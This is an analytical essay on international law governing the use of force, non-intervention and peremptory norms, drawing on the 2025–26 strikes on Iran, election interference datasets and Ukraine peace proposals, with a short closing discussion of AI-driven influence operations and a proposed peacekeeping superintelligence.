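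Few governments have tried to turn that verdict into law. In 2000 the Group of 77, an association of more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention". Britain, the most prominent of the few states that claim such a right, set out three conditions in its 2018 legal position on Syria: convincing and generally accepted evidence of extreme suffering that needs urgent relief, no practicable alternative to force, and force limited to what relief requires. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, calls the claim to a unilateral right an outlier and warns that it is open to manipulation. In 2022 Russia said it was invading Ukraine partly to stop a genocide of Russian speakers, but the ICJ said it had seen no evidence of one.

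Britain's conditions would easily rule out Russia's claim if someone other than Russia applied them. They are harder to apply to Kosovo itself, where the evidence was good but much of the killing and most of the expulsions had not yet happened. Waiting until a catastrophe is well under way saves fewer people, but allowing earlier intervention makes the rule easier to abuse.

### What the 2005 summit settled

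Kosovo, and the world's failure to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994, led Canada to sponsor a commission on intervention. Its 2001 report introduced the phrase "responsibility to protect". The commission preferred action through the Security Council but discussed alternatives, such as the General Assembly and regional organisations, in case of deadlock. It also urged the permanent members not to veto rescue operations where their vital interests weren't at stake.

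World leaders adopted a narrower version at the UN's World Summit in 2005. They agreed that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state is "manifestly failing" to do so and peaceful means are inadequate, other states are prepared to act collectively "through the Security Council", case by case. The agreement settled that a government can't dismiss such crimes as an internal affair. Because the doctrine covers only these four crimes, a coup, a famine or ordinary repression would not be enough to justify collective action under it.

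The summit left all other decisions about force to the Council, including whether to use it. The text creates no duty to intervene, does not restrict the veto and offers no alternative if the Council is deadlocked. It is a General Assembly resolution, so it is not binding law. The Council cited the responsibility to protect when it authorised force in Libya in 2011, and the civil war that followed made many governments warier of the idea.

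The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, though it has never used this power. Because members agreed to this in advance, such an intervention would be easier to defend than NATO's action in Kosovo, but the treaty does not override the Charter.

### Intervention by invitation

Nearly all states accept that a government may invite foreign troops in. Strictly speaking, this is not an exception to Article 2(4), because force a state has agreed to is not force against that state. France sent troops to Mali in 2013 at the Malian government's request, to fight jihadist groups advancing from the north, and few governments objected. If governments could not ask for help, any well-armed rebellion could overthrow the weakest of them. The consent must be genuine, and the troops must stay within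 its terms and leave when the government withdraws it.

It is hard to decide who can consent on a state's behalf. In December 1979 the Soviet Union said that Afghanistan's government had asked for its troops. Those troops then killed the Afghan president, and Moscow installed a replacement, who endorsed the invitation. In 2014 Russia showed the Security Council a letter from Viktor Yanukovych, the president of Ukraine, requesting Russian troops. He had fled the capital, parliament had voted to remove him, and most governments dismissed the letter. In 2015 Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, who had also been driven from his capital, asked Saudi Arabia and its allies to intervene. Most governments accepted his request, and the Council continued to treat him as the legitimate president.

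The two cases differ, since Ukraine's parliament had removed Yanukovych while an armed movement had overthrown Hadi. But there is no agreed test for how much control a government can lose before its consent stops counting. Some lawyers think that once a civil war has engulfed a country, nobody outside may help either side, because the war is over who governs. States have not consistently followed that view. An enforcer that can choose which government to recognise can therefore sometimes get the consent it needs by recognising one that will invite it in.

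### One attack under every reading

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military bases and senior officials on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. Lawyers disagreed about whether Israel's attack was lawful. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defended it as self-defence, while Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) found no ongoing or imminent Iranian attack that could justify it.

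On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They carried out close to 900 strikes in twelve hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with many senior commanders. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations claimed that the United States was defending itself and Israel in "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran. The Mission listed hostile acts going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, including more than 100 attacks on American personnel in Syria and Iraq between 2021 and 2024, and said the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

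| Reading of the law | Was the attack lawful? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Council authorisation | No | Neither country asked for it |
| Self-defence only after an armed attack | No | Washington identified no Iranian attack on either country since June 2025 |
| Self-defence against an attack about to happen | No | Neither country produced evidence that Iran was about to strike |
| Self-defence at the last opportunity | No, on the public evidence | The 2025 strikes had set back the nuclear programme, and talks were due to continue |
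| Pre-emption against a distant threat | Yes, if force was the only remedy | Iran's missiles, nuclear work and threats to destroy Israel |
| Continuation of an existing conflict | Yes, if the earlier force was lawful and the conflict never ended | Whether the 2025 ceasefire ended the right to use force |
| Collective self-defence of Israel | Only if Israel had a right to use force itself | Israel's own legal case |
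| "Unwilling or unable" | No | It covers strikes on armed groups, not on the leaders and forces of a state |
| Rescue from mass atrocity | No | The killing of protesters peaked in January, and the campaign was not designed to protect them |
| Invitation | No | Iran's government did not consent |

The attack could be lawful without depending on another state's rights only as pre-emption, which hardly any state accepts, or as part of an ongoing conflict. The American case therefore rests on the second reading. The State Department argued in April that the United States did not need to show imminence, because a state in an ongoing conflict need not justify each new operation. On its account, Iran had been attacking the United States and Israel for years, and the two had been lawfully fighting back since June 2025 at the latest. It described the ceasefire as a pause for negotiations, during which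 all sides prepared for more fighting. Israel takes a similar position, and Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends it.

Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who used to help draft such letters, disputes nearly every step. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, he points out that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion legal. The existence of a conflict, which the capture of a single soldier can be enough to start, determines whether the laws protecting prisoners and civilians apply. It does not determine whether a state may resort to force.

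Finucane's reply to the April statement, Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, adds that President Trump had declared an "Official END" to the 2025 war, and that the State Department had listed it among eight wars he had ended. The department relied mainly on a 2016 speech about armed groups by Brian Egan, then its legal adviser. Egan said that a state need not show imminence again before each strike, but he did not say it could stop asking whether force was necessary. Finucane also notes that Iran's two missile and drone barrages against Israel in 2024 both followed Israeli attacks on Iranian or allied targets.

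Finucane has the stronger argument. If an old conflict could justify any later attack, a ceasefire would protect nobody, and Iran could have used the same argument to bomb Tel Aviv or an American base the day before. The State Department is more convincing when it says that a short lull between strikes need not end a right of self-defence. But eight months had passed. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, had accepted the ongoing-conflict argument in 2025 but found it much harder to accept in 2026. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, they cite the ceasefires and the damage already done to Iran's nuclear programme.

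Secretary of State Marco Rubio also briefly argued that the United States had to strike first because Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. Eliav Lieblich, whom D’Alessandra quotes, answers that a state can't claim self-defence against retaliation for an attack it is helping to carry out. American intelligence had helped Israel to find Khamenei. On the defence of Israel, the March letter mentioned close co-operation but no request for help. Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026) reported that Washington acknowledged a request in April, nearly two months into the war.

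### The user of force judges first

Under all of these exceptions but Council authorisation, the state that wants to use force is the first to decide whether the conditions are met. It judges whether an attack is imminent, whether a neighbour has done enough about an armed group, or which rival politician speaks for a country. Much of the evidence is its own secret intelligence. It sends its explanation to the Council afterwards; the American letter came ten days later.

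Domestic law also lets people act on their own judgement of self-defence. Someone who shoots an intruder decides on the spot, but a court can later disagree and send them to prison. States' claims of self-defence often never receive such a review. On 11 March 2026 the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking its Arab neighbours. Khachatryan notes that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli attack that had started the war, and attributes the omission to the American veto.

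Over time this tends to widen the exceptions. Muharemović argues that powerful states have stretched each one without effective sanction, until a government lawyer could make a passable argument for almost any use of force. The ICJ was more hopeful in the Nicaragua case, reasoning that a state which pleads an exception confirms the rule. That is partly true, and no permanent member has declared Article 2(4) obsolete. But when American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Washington called it a law enforcement operation, intending to place it entirely outside Article 2(4).

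Defenders of flexible standards reply that strict ones also cause harm. Shany and Cohen argue that the Council did nothing effective about a state openly committed to destroying another, while the law required Israel to wait until an attack was imminent. Vague exceptions let states act when the Council can't, and the Council sometimes approves later, as it did after West African states intervened in Liberia and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. On this view, other governments police the exceptions by punishing states that stretch them for a bad cause and tolerating those that do so for a good one.

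Reactions to the Iran war give this theory some support. Britain at first refused to let American bombers use the base at Diego Garcia, and Spain restricted military co-operation. D'Alessandra reports that other allies offered help only with defending Gulf states or escorting tankers once the fighting had stopped, and interprets this as concern about their own legal liability. These refusals made the war harder to fight but did not prevent it.

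The reactions also followed political loyalties more closely than law. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours, though Canada's prime minister later called it inconsistent with international law. Germany's chancellor said this was no time to lecture allies. China and Russia condemned the attack, though Russia was occupying part of Ukraine. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply to Shany and Cohen, objects that neither Washington nor Jerusalem proposed a rule they would let other states use. It also suggests that some of the allies who stayed quiet may have been afraid of the American president.

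When other states' reactions restrain the use of force, they do so because the state using force needs something from others, such as bases, ships, trade or votes. The United States needed some of these in 2026 and still went to war without them. A dominant enforcer would need them even less, and the governments judging its excuses would have more reason to fear it.

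## Non-intervention and coercion without force

A government can get its way abroad without breaking Article 2(4), for example by paying a neighbour's opposition, cutting off trade or tampering with an election. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters that each state has the right to decide for itself. A minimal order needs this rule as much as the ban on force, but states agree on much less of its content.

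### Article 2(7) and the rule between states

Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter restrains only the UN itself, although critics of foreign meddling often cite it. South Africa invoked it for decades to keep apartheid off the UN's agenda. The General Assembly debated apartheid anyway, on the view that discussing a subject is not intervening in it. In 1977 the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa, which the article's exception for enforcement measures allows.

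The rule against a government secretly funding a party in another country comes from customary law, not Article 2(7). In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice acknowledged that the Charter does not spell out this rule, but reasoned that the drafters never meant to list every principle of international law. The judges also acknowledged that breaches were "not infrequent", but gave more weight to how governments defended their conduct. American officials had publicly cited Nicaragua's ideology and foreign alignments to explain their hostility, but the only legal justification they pleaded was self-defence. Since states that intervened were not claiming a right to do so, the Court concluded that states have no general right to support an opposition abroad because its cause seems worthy.

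### The two-part test

The Court held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy.

As a state takes on obligations, it has fewer matters it may decide freely. In 1979 Nicaragua's new rulers told the Organization of American States that they planned to hold free elections, and the US Congress later accused them of breaking their word. The Court said that a state can legally bind itself to hold elections, but found that Nicaragua had made only a political promise. Even a binding promise would have been owed to the Organization, which alone could have monitored it, and the United States had no "special responsibility" to enforce it.

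The second condition, coercion, causes more trouble because the Court never defined it, despite calling it "the very essence" of unlawful intervention. *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) found no definition in later judgments or scholarship either. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Revisiting Coercion* (2023) quotes Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, who called the concept "undertheorized and underdeveloped".

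*Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (Milanovic, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of coercion. In coercion as extortion, a state threatens or inflicts harm to extract a concession. In coercion as control, it takes away the victim's ability to make or carry out its own choice, perhaps without the victim noticing. Several common forms of meddling are unlawful only if the second, broader meaning is correct.

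### Five hard cases

**Funding rebels** is the easiest case to classify. The Court held that sending money to the contras was intervention, though not force. It was enough that the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua's government by supporting fighters who wanted to overthrow it, whether or not the United States shared that aim. Giving food and medicine would have been lawful only if they went to everyone in need in Nicaragua, not just to the contras and their dependents. An invitation from the opposition would not have made the funding lawful, since almost any state could find an opposition group willing to issue one.

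**Secret payments to a party** are harder to classify. Before Thailand's 1969 election, the United States covertly gave millions of dollars to one of the parties. Nobody threatened Thailand, so this was not extortion. It might count as control if the money decided the result, but that is hard to prove. The 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration can be read either way. It forbids states to finance the "violent overthrow" of a foreign government, which suggests that financing a peaceful campaign is different. But it also gives every state the right to choose its political system "without interference in any form by another State".

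**Broad economic sanctions** clearly pressure a government. Nicaragua complained that the United States had ended economic aid, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. Its lawyers conceded that some of these steps were lawful on their own but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The Court rejected the argument in one sentence without explaining why, but it found that the embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries.

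Western governments generally hold that a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty forbids it. Many developing countries disagree. The Friendly Relations Declaration bars states from using economic measures to coerce one another into giving up their sovereign rights, and since 1992 the General Assembly has repeatedly called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba.

Milanovic cautions against excluding economic measures from the definition of coercion just because some sanctions seem justified. He would instead ask whether the target was free to do what the sanctions are meant to stop. Sanctions to make Russia leave Ukraine would pass this test, because no state is free to invade another, but sanctions to make a country privatise its railways would fail. Using this test is more candid than denying that embargoes are coercive, but the government imposing the sanctions still decides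 in the first instance what the target's obligations are.

A threat to withhold help is harder to classify than an embargo. *Inside Jobs*, from the Ralph Bunche Institute, reports that before Argentina's legislative elections in October 2025, President Trump threatened to deny the country a $20 billion aid package if President Javier Milei's party lost, and the party won. This looks like extortion because it backed a demand with a threat, over a choice that belonged to Argentine voters. But the United States did not owe Argentina the money, and the Court had found that cutting off US aid to Nicaragua was not unlawful intervention.

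**Election hacking** that changes the vote count takes the decision away from the voters, and both the American and British governments have said that it would break the non-intervention rule. It involves no demand, so it is coercive only in the sense of control. The law is less clear when hackers steal a party's emails and publish them, as Russia did in the American election of 2016. *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* points out that coercion may be missing, and that lawyers have long regarded spying as a breach of domestic law only. Wheatley (2021), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-Intervention Principle*, describes a "legal grey zone" in which foreign powers can seemingly act with impunity.

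**Mass persuasion with true statements** is the hardest case. Suppose a foreign government uses thousands of fake accounts to send voters accurate reports of a candidate's corruption. The voters are better informed and can still vote as they like. Few lawyers would call this coercion, though hiding the source arguably deprives voters of information they need to judge the reports. In 1981 the General Assembly declared that states must abstain from "hostile propaganda" intended to interfere in another country's affairs, but most Western governments voted against the text. A rule that broad would let a dictator treat honest foreign reporting as a breach.

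### Counting the interventions

*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2016) counts attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help or hurt one side in a foreign national election between 1946 and 2000. The act had to be deliberate and costly, such as funding a campaign or threatening to withdraw aid. Levin excluded praise for a candidate and neutral help with running the vote. For covert cases, he required strong evidence, such as an official admission, government documents or testimony from a reliable former official.

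He found 117 interventions, 81 of them American and 36 Soviet or Russian. They affected about one in nine competitive elections, and 64 per cent of the interventions were unknown to voters before election day. By comparison, the same two powers carried out 53 significant military interventions in those years. The two powers backed opposing sides in only seven elections, although officials have often excused their meddling by saying the other side was doing it too. An intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about three percentage points on average, enough to decide a close race.

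The true totals are probably higher. Levin stopped at 2000 so that evidence about recent covert operations would have time to emerge, and he accepts that he may still have missed some. He left out China, France and Britain because too little is known about their secret activities, so he may have recorded some elections as free of intervention when they were not. The balance between the United States and the Soviet Union also depends on the surviving evidence. Levin could use declassified documents and congressional investigations for the United States, but for the Soviet Union he relied mainly on notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled KGB archivist, compiled over twelve years and smuggled to the West.

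Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended the dataset to 2014 and looked again for cases missing from the earlier period. The number of cases grew by 37.4 per cent, to about 161, while the period covered grew by 25.5 per cent. The faster growth in cases could reflect older operations that had since come to light, more frequent meddling, or both. The new version still ends just before what Way and Casey (2018) describe as a dramatic expansion of Russian interference, which from 2015 reached elections in the United States, Germany, France and Britain.

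Levin told WLRN (2016) that he did not count coups, such as those the United States backed in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke covers these in *Covert Regime Change*, a 2018 book on American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. She searched archives for assassination plots, sponsored coups and secret aid to dissidents, and counted failures as well as successes. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that she identified seventy attempts between 1947 and 1989, of which sixty-four were covert and six were open.

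O'Rourke, as quoted by War on the Rocks (2019), reports that covert interventions failed more than 60 per cent of the time and that most did not stay covert. Both estimates may be somewhat too high, because the dataset cannot include operations that are still secret, and a botched coup is more likely to become public than a successful bribe. Her total can't simply be added to Levin's, since some of her covert cases were also attempts to swing elections.

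### Harder to enforce than the ban on force

The world usually learns of an invasion within hours, but historians needed decades to confirm many of the cases in these datasets. By then, the governments that foreign money helped to elect had long since left office. An enforcer can order an army to withdraw from occupied land, but it has no comparable remedy for an election held twenty years ago.

Foreign influence can also build up gradually. A state might lend money to friendly businesses, buy a newspaper and train young politicians over many years without any one step being clearly coercive. Some of these acts differ from ordinary diplomacy only in their purpose. Levin counts campaign training as an intervention if a foreign power offers it to only one side, but as neutral assistance if it is available to every party.

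States often don't complain about foreign interference in their elections. A government that won with foreign help has no reason to, and HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024) reports Levin's finding that even when an intervention fails, the target country usually rebuilds relations with the power responsible. This silence matters because only the victim may legally take counter-measures against an intervention, so an outside enforcer would again need some other authority.

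Levin calls most electoral interventions "inside jobs". A foreign power seldom knows which voters to target or what will persuade them, so it works closely with the party it is helping. Much of the evidence is therefore in that party's accounts and private messages. In about half of Levin's cases, the party was already in government. Since a government may invite intervention, an incumbent might claim that the state had consented to the funding. The better view is that a leader who asks for campaign funds acts for a party rather than the state, but the Court has not ruled on this.

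To stop such payments before an election, an enforcer would have to monitor bank transfers and political communications inside every country. Monitoring alone may not break the non-intervention rule, since spying is not usually coercive. But the enforcer would collect enough secrets to blackmail many of the politicians it was supposed to protect. The Court faced a smaller version of this problem when Britain swept mines off Albania and also argued that it was securing evidence for an international tribunal. The judges thought intervention "perhaps still less admissible" for that purpose, partly because it might pervert the administration of justice.

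States could agree to monitoring by treaty, just as they can bind themselves to hold elections. That would solve the legal problem, but incumbent governments would be the ones consenting, and many would be happy to have a powerful outsider investigate their opponents. Alternatively, an enforcer could act only against altered vote counts and open threats. This would require much less surveillance, but it would not stop most of the interventions Levin found.

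Wu argues in the *Harvard International Law Journal* that international law should sometimes prohibit even "paternalistic interference", meaning peaceful meddling supposedly for the target's benefit, partly because lofty aims often conceal self-interest. The same objection would apply to an enforcer that steered a country's politics to protect them from foreign influence.

### Influence operations run by AI

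Patell and Guest warn that a state with very powerful AI might interfere abroad through "immaculately designed influence operations". Levin is sceptical that AI will make election meddling more common. He thinks the main difficulty has always been knowing which fake news will change votes, not producing it, and he does not expect new technology to solve that. He worries more about voting machines and online voting, which could let hackers change the count directly.

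Levin's objection is strong against systems that only produce propaganda cheaply, but weaker against the kind Patell and Guest have in mind. A system that could predict how particular voters would react would supply the knowledge that foreign powers now get from local politicians. Foreign powers would no longer need those politicians' help to intervene, so fewer people could expose the interventions.

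Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, but developers would still have to decide what counts as interference. For example, they would have to decide whether a system may help a foreign ministry write truthful advertisements for another country's election, and international law gives no agreed answer. Checking compliance could also be intrusive. Patell and Guest note that inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing hardware inside the United States to show that it had no undisclosed AI systems.

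*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a peacekeeping superhuman AI. It calls for "minimally intrusive surveillance" and would have the AI prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. Several readers objected in the comments. One argued that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. Another doubted that the AI could reliably separate legitimate influence from propaganda.

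A third commenter offered a partial solution to the surveillance problem. Human inspectors searching for biological weapons cannot forget what else they see, but an AI inspector could report only on weapons and have the rest of its memory erased. Another reader replied that governments would still be tempted to use the access for other purposes. Erasing the inspector's memory would also help much less in a search for foreign influence, because the inspector would have to examine, remember and report on people's political activity.

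## Peremptory norms: rules that states cannot bargain away

States can set aside most rules of international law by agreement. For example, a warship may not normally board another country's merchant ships on the high seas, but two governments can sign a treaty that lets each navy search the other country's ships for drugs. A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens* norm, is a rule of general international law that no agreement can set aside. If the ban on aggression has this status, two powerful states cannot lawfully settle a quarrel by agreeing that one of them may invade a third.

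### How a norm qualifies

The definition comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded. The article defines such a norm as one that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts as allowing no derogation, meaning that states cannot opt out of it. Only a later norm of the same character can modify it. Under Article 64, when a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void and terminates.

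The Convention does not list any peremptory norms. The fullest guidance is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 non-binding conclusions from a UN body of legal experts. To qualify, a rule must belong to general international law, usually as custom, and states must accept that nobody may depart from it. Acceptance by "a very large and representative majority" is enough. A state can exempt itself from an ordinary customary rule by persistently objecting while the rule is forming, but it cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm this way. Objections from several states may, however, stop a rule from becoming peremptory.

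A duty owed to all states (an obligation *erga omnes*) is one whose breach any state may complain about, whereas a peremptory norm is one that states cannot contract out of. According to the Commission, every peremptory norm creates duties owed to all, but some duties owed to all, such as protecting the environment of the deep seabed, need not be peremptory. The Gambia relied on a shared duty of this kind when it sued Myanmar at the ICJ over an alleged genocide on another continent. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation, but it can't claim compensation for itself.

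The Commission attached a list of eight norms that it had previously called peremptory:

- the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery and torture
- the ban on racial discrimination and apartheid
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which limit how armies fight
- the right of self-determination

The International Law Commission did not test the norms on its list against its own criteria, and it stressed that the list is incomplete. The list is still a poor match for a minimal order. It omits non-intervention, and most of its norms restrict what a government may do to people under its own rule. An enforcer that upheld the whole list would have to examine every society's internal affairs.

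The Commission asked the General Assembly to commend the conclusions to governments. Members could not agree to do so in 2022, and a 2023 UN draft resolution took note of the conclusions and governments' comments on them.

### Void treaties and non-recognition

A treaty that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm is void as a whole, even if only one clause conflicts. The parties must undo, as far as possible, whatever they did under that clause. A party can't abandon a treaty just by declaring it void. The Commission recommends that it first notify the other states, normally wait at least three months for objections, and hold off if an objecting state offers to take the dispute to the ICJ.

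Gross or systematic breaches also require every other state not to recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it, and to cooperate to end it "through lawful means". A breach of a peremptory norm therefore does not excuse an enforcer for breaking other rules, and a state that could not lawfully use force before the breach gains no new right to do so.

At the General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice applied these duties to Israel's occupation of the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza. Its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* found that Israel's settlements and the extension of its law amounted to annexing large parts of the territory. The court held that security concerns could not override the ban on acquiring territory by force, and declared Israel's continued presence unlawful by eleven votes to four.

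The Court added, by twelve votes to three, that no state may recognise the situation as legal or help to maintain it. Governments must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings, avoid trade that may entrench the occupation, and keep their embassies from implying recognition. They must also refuse to accept changes to the territory's status "except as agreed by the parties through negotiations". The Court called self-determination peremptory in cases of foreign occupation, but it based the duty of non-recognition on the importance of obligations owed to all. The Court's advisory opinions are not binding (United Nations, 2024).

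Non-recognition doesn't remove an occupying army, but it does preserve the victim's claim. In 1971 the ICJ told states not to recognise South Africa's presence in Namibia. The Court made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, so that the policy would not punish Namibians. South Africa stayed for nearly two more decades. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1940, and in 1991 the Baltic states could present their independence as restored rather than new.

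### How much of the ban on force is peremptory?

Article 2(4) has exceptions for self-defence and for force authorised by the Security Council. These are usually considered compatible with a rule that allows no derogation, because an exception is part of the rule and applies to everyone, whereas a derogation is a private agreement to set the rule aside. Similarly, the law against murder allows for self-defence, but two people can't sign a contract allowing one of them to kill a third.

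This answer works only if the exceptions are part of the norm's definition. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility list self-defence among the circumstances that excuse an otherwise wrongful act, and its 2022 conclusions bar states from using any of those circumstances to excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. If the whole ban on force were peremptory and self-defence were only an excuse, no state could lawfully use force to defend itself. Lawyers who consider the whole ban peremptory therefore have to write the exceptions into it, and governments disagree about several of them, such as strikes to prevent an imminent attack.

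Limiting peremptory status to the ban on aggression avoids this problem, since lawful self-defence is not aggression. In 1966 the Commission called the Charter's law on the use of force "a conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule, but its 2001 and 2022 lists include only the ban on aggression from that law. The Commission has not said whether it meant to narrow its position. The narrower view has a weakness, because the General Assembly's definition of aggression leaves the Security Council free to decide what counts as aggression.

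The choice between the two views affects treaties that consent to force in advance. In the 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's independence, Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved a right to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order, and Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974. If the whole ban on force is peremptory, either the treaty is void or it did not permit force. If only the ban on aggression is peremptory, the treaty might have permitted a limited operation, though hardly the lasting occupation of more than a third of the island.

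It also affects whether new exceptions can develop. The legal scholars Aniel de Beer and Dire Tladi, whose article on Syria the Commission quotes, point out that if the ban on force is peremptory, states could create a right of humanitarian intervention only by accepting the new exception as peremptory too.

The narrower view is better supported. Nearly every government agrees that no treaty can legalise a war of conquest, but there is no comparable agreement about minor uses of force or the outer limits of self-defence.

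### Can the Security Council authorise a breach?

The Council's authorisation of force to free Kuwait in 1990 was consistent with the peremptory ban on force, because the ban allows collective action against an aggressor. A resolution requiring states to recognise a conquest would conflict with a peremptory norm. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 of the Charter their Charter obligations prevail over other treaties. But the Commission concluded that a Council decision creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm.

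Three permanent members had doubts. The United States cautioned against general pronouncements on the subject, Britain said there was no state practice of refusing to comply on this ground, and Russia warned that states could misread the conclusion in a way that would undermine the Council's work. The Commission thinks a direct conflict is highly unlikely and wants states to interpret resolutions to avoid one.

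The war in Bosnia came close to testing whether a peremptory norm can override a Security Council resolution. In 1991 the Council imposed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia, which left Bosnia's government badly outgunned when fighting began there the next year. Elihu Lauterpacht, a judge in Bosnia's genocide case at the ICJ, suggested in 1993 that the embargo might have lost its legal force because it was unintentionally helping those committing genocide. The full Court did not take up the point, and the embargo lasted until the war ended.

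National courts can sometimes review how their own governments carry out a Security Council resolution. In 2007 Switzerland's highest court accepted that peremptory norms limit the duty to apply Council sanctions. Youssef Nada, the businessman challenging the sanctions, still lost because the judges did not consider the fair-hearing rights he relied on to be peremptory.

### Ceding conquered land: Ukraine

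Treaties imposed by force were once binding, but under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state procures it through force, or the threat of force, in violation of the Charter's principles. The article does not protect a defeated aggressor, because lawful self-defence does not violate the Charter. It also doesn't cover economic pressure. Developing countries tried to include it at the Vienna conference, but delegates settled for a separate declaration condemning it. If the United States withheld weapons until Ukraine signed a peace treaty, the treaty could be void because of Russia's invasion, but not because of the American pressure alone.

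In March 2022, the General Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine as aggression. A treaty giving Russia title to the land it has seized would therefore probably be void, and Ukraine could not make it valid later just by failing to object.

Recent American proposals have mostly avoided outright cession. In October, Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) described a plan to remove troops from part of eastern Ukraine. Under the plan, Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in exchange for investment and European Union membership. In November, American negotiators proposed redrawing the boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk, the two provinces that make up the Donbas. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026), Russia could then claim both provinces in full without receiving the cities Ukraine still holds.

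Ukraine rejected a U.S. proposal to redraw the borders of Donetsk and Luhansk, and a source close to its negotiators said that it would never recognise Russian control of occupied land (Meduza, *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders*, 2026). The Moscow Times described the talks as deadlocked over Moscow's demand for about 5,200 square kilometres of the Donbas that its army has failed to capture (*Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky then said that American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas in return for NATO membership (YAC News, *U.S. sought Donbas withdrawal for NATO seat, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). By 7 December European governments had outlined a format for talks that includes a working group on territory (Nowakowsky, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks,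 develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, 2026).

| Possible term | Would Russia gain title? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire along the front line | No | Easiest to defend, since Ukraine keeps its claim |
| Demilitarised zone in the Donbas | No | Open to challenge if Ukraine accepts it because of the invasion |
| Redrawn provincial boundaries | No | Ukraine may arrange its own provinces, but must not be forced to |
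| Withdrawal in return for NATO membership | Only if the treaty also ceded the land | A benefit from other states would not cancel Russia's coercion |
| Formal cession | Yes, on paper | Probably void |

Taken literally, Article 52 would also invalidate many ceasefires, because the losing side agrees to them under fire. Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw from Kosovo while NATO was bombing it, but governments treated the agreement as valid and the Security Council built on it. States seem more willing to accept coerced agreements that stop the fighting than ones that transfer land.

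Some people would let the victim decide whether to give up land for peace. If Ukrainians preferred a smaller country to more years of war, a rule that voided the treaty could prolong the war by giving Russia less reason to sign. But a valid treaty would reward the invasion and encourage later ones, which would harm other countries. The 2024 opinion leaves room for negotiated borders, but it's hard to call Ukraine's consent free while an invading army occupies about a fifth of the country.

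A ceasefire without recognition would stop the killing and preserve Ukraine's claim. But it could still reward Russia. Hathaway and Patrick warned in August 2025 that a settlement might effectively cede control of much of the occupied land. An unresolved claim can also lead to another war, as it did in Nagorno-Karabakh.

### A carve-out for Taiwan

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* considers a bargain of this kind, made before any invasion. It suggests that the major powers might have to add "an explicit carve-out" for Taiwan to persuade China to accept an AI that stops invasions. It calls this sad but perhaps necessary, and compares such disputes to the one over the slave trade when Americans drafted their constitution. The comparison is worrying because a treaty protecting the slave trade would now be void.

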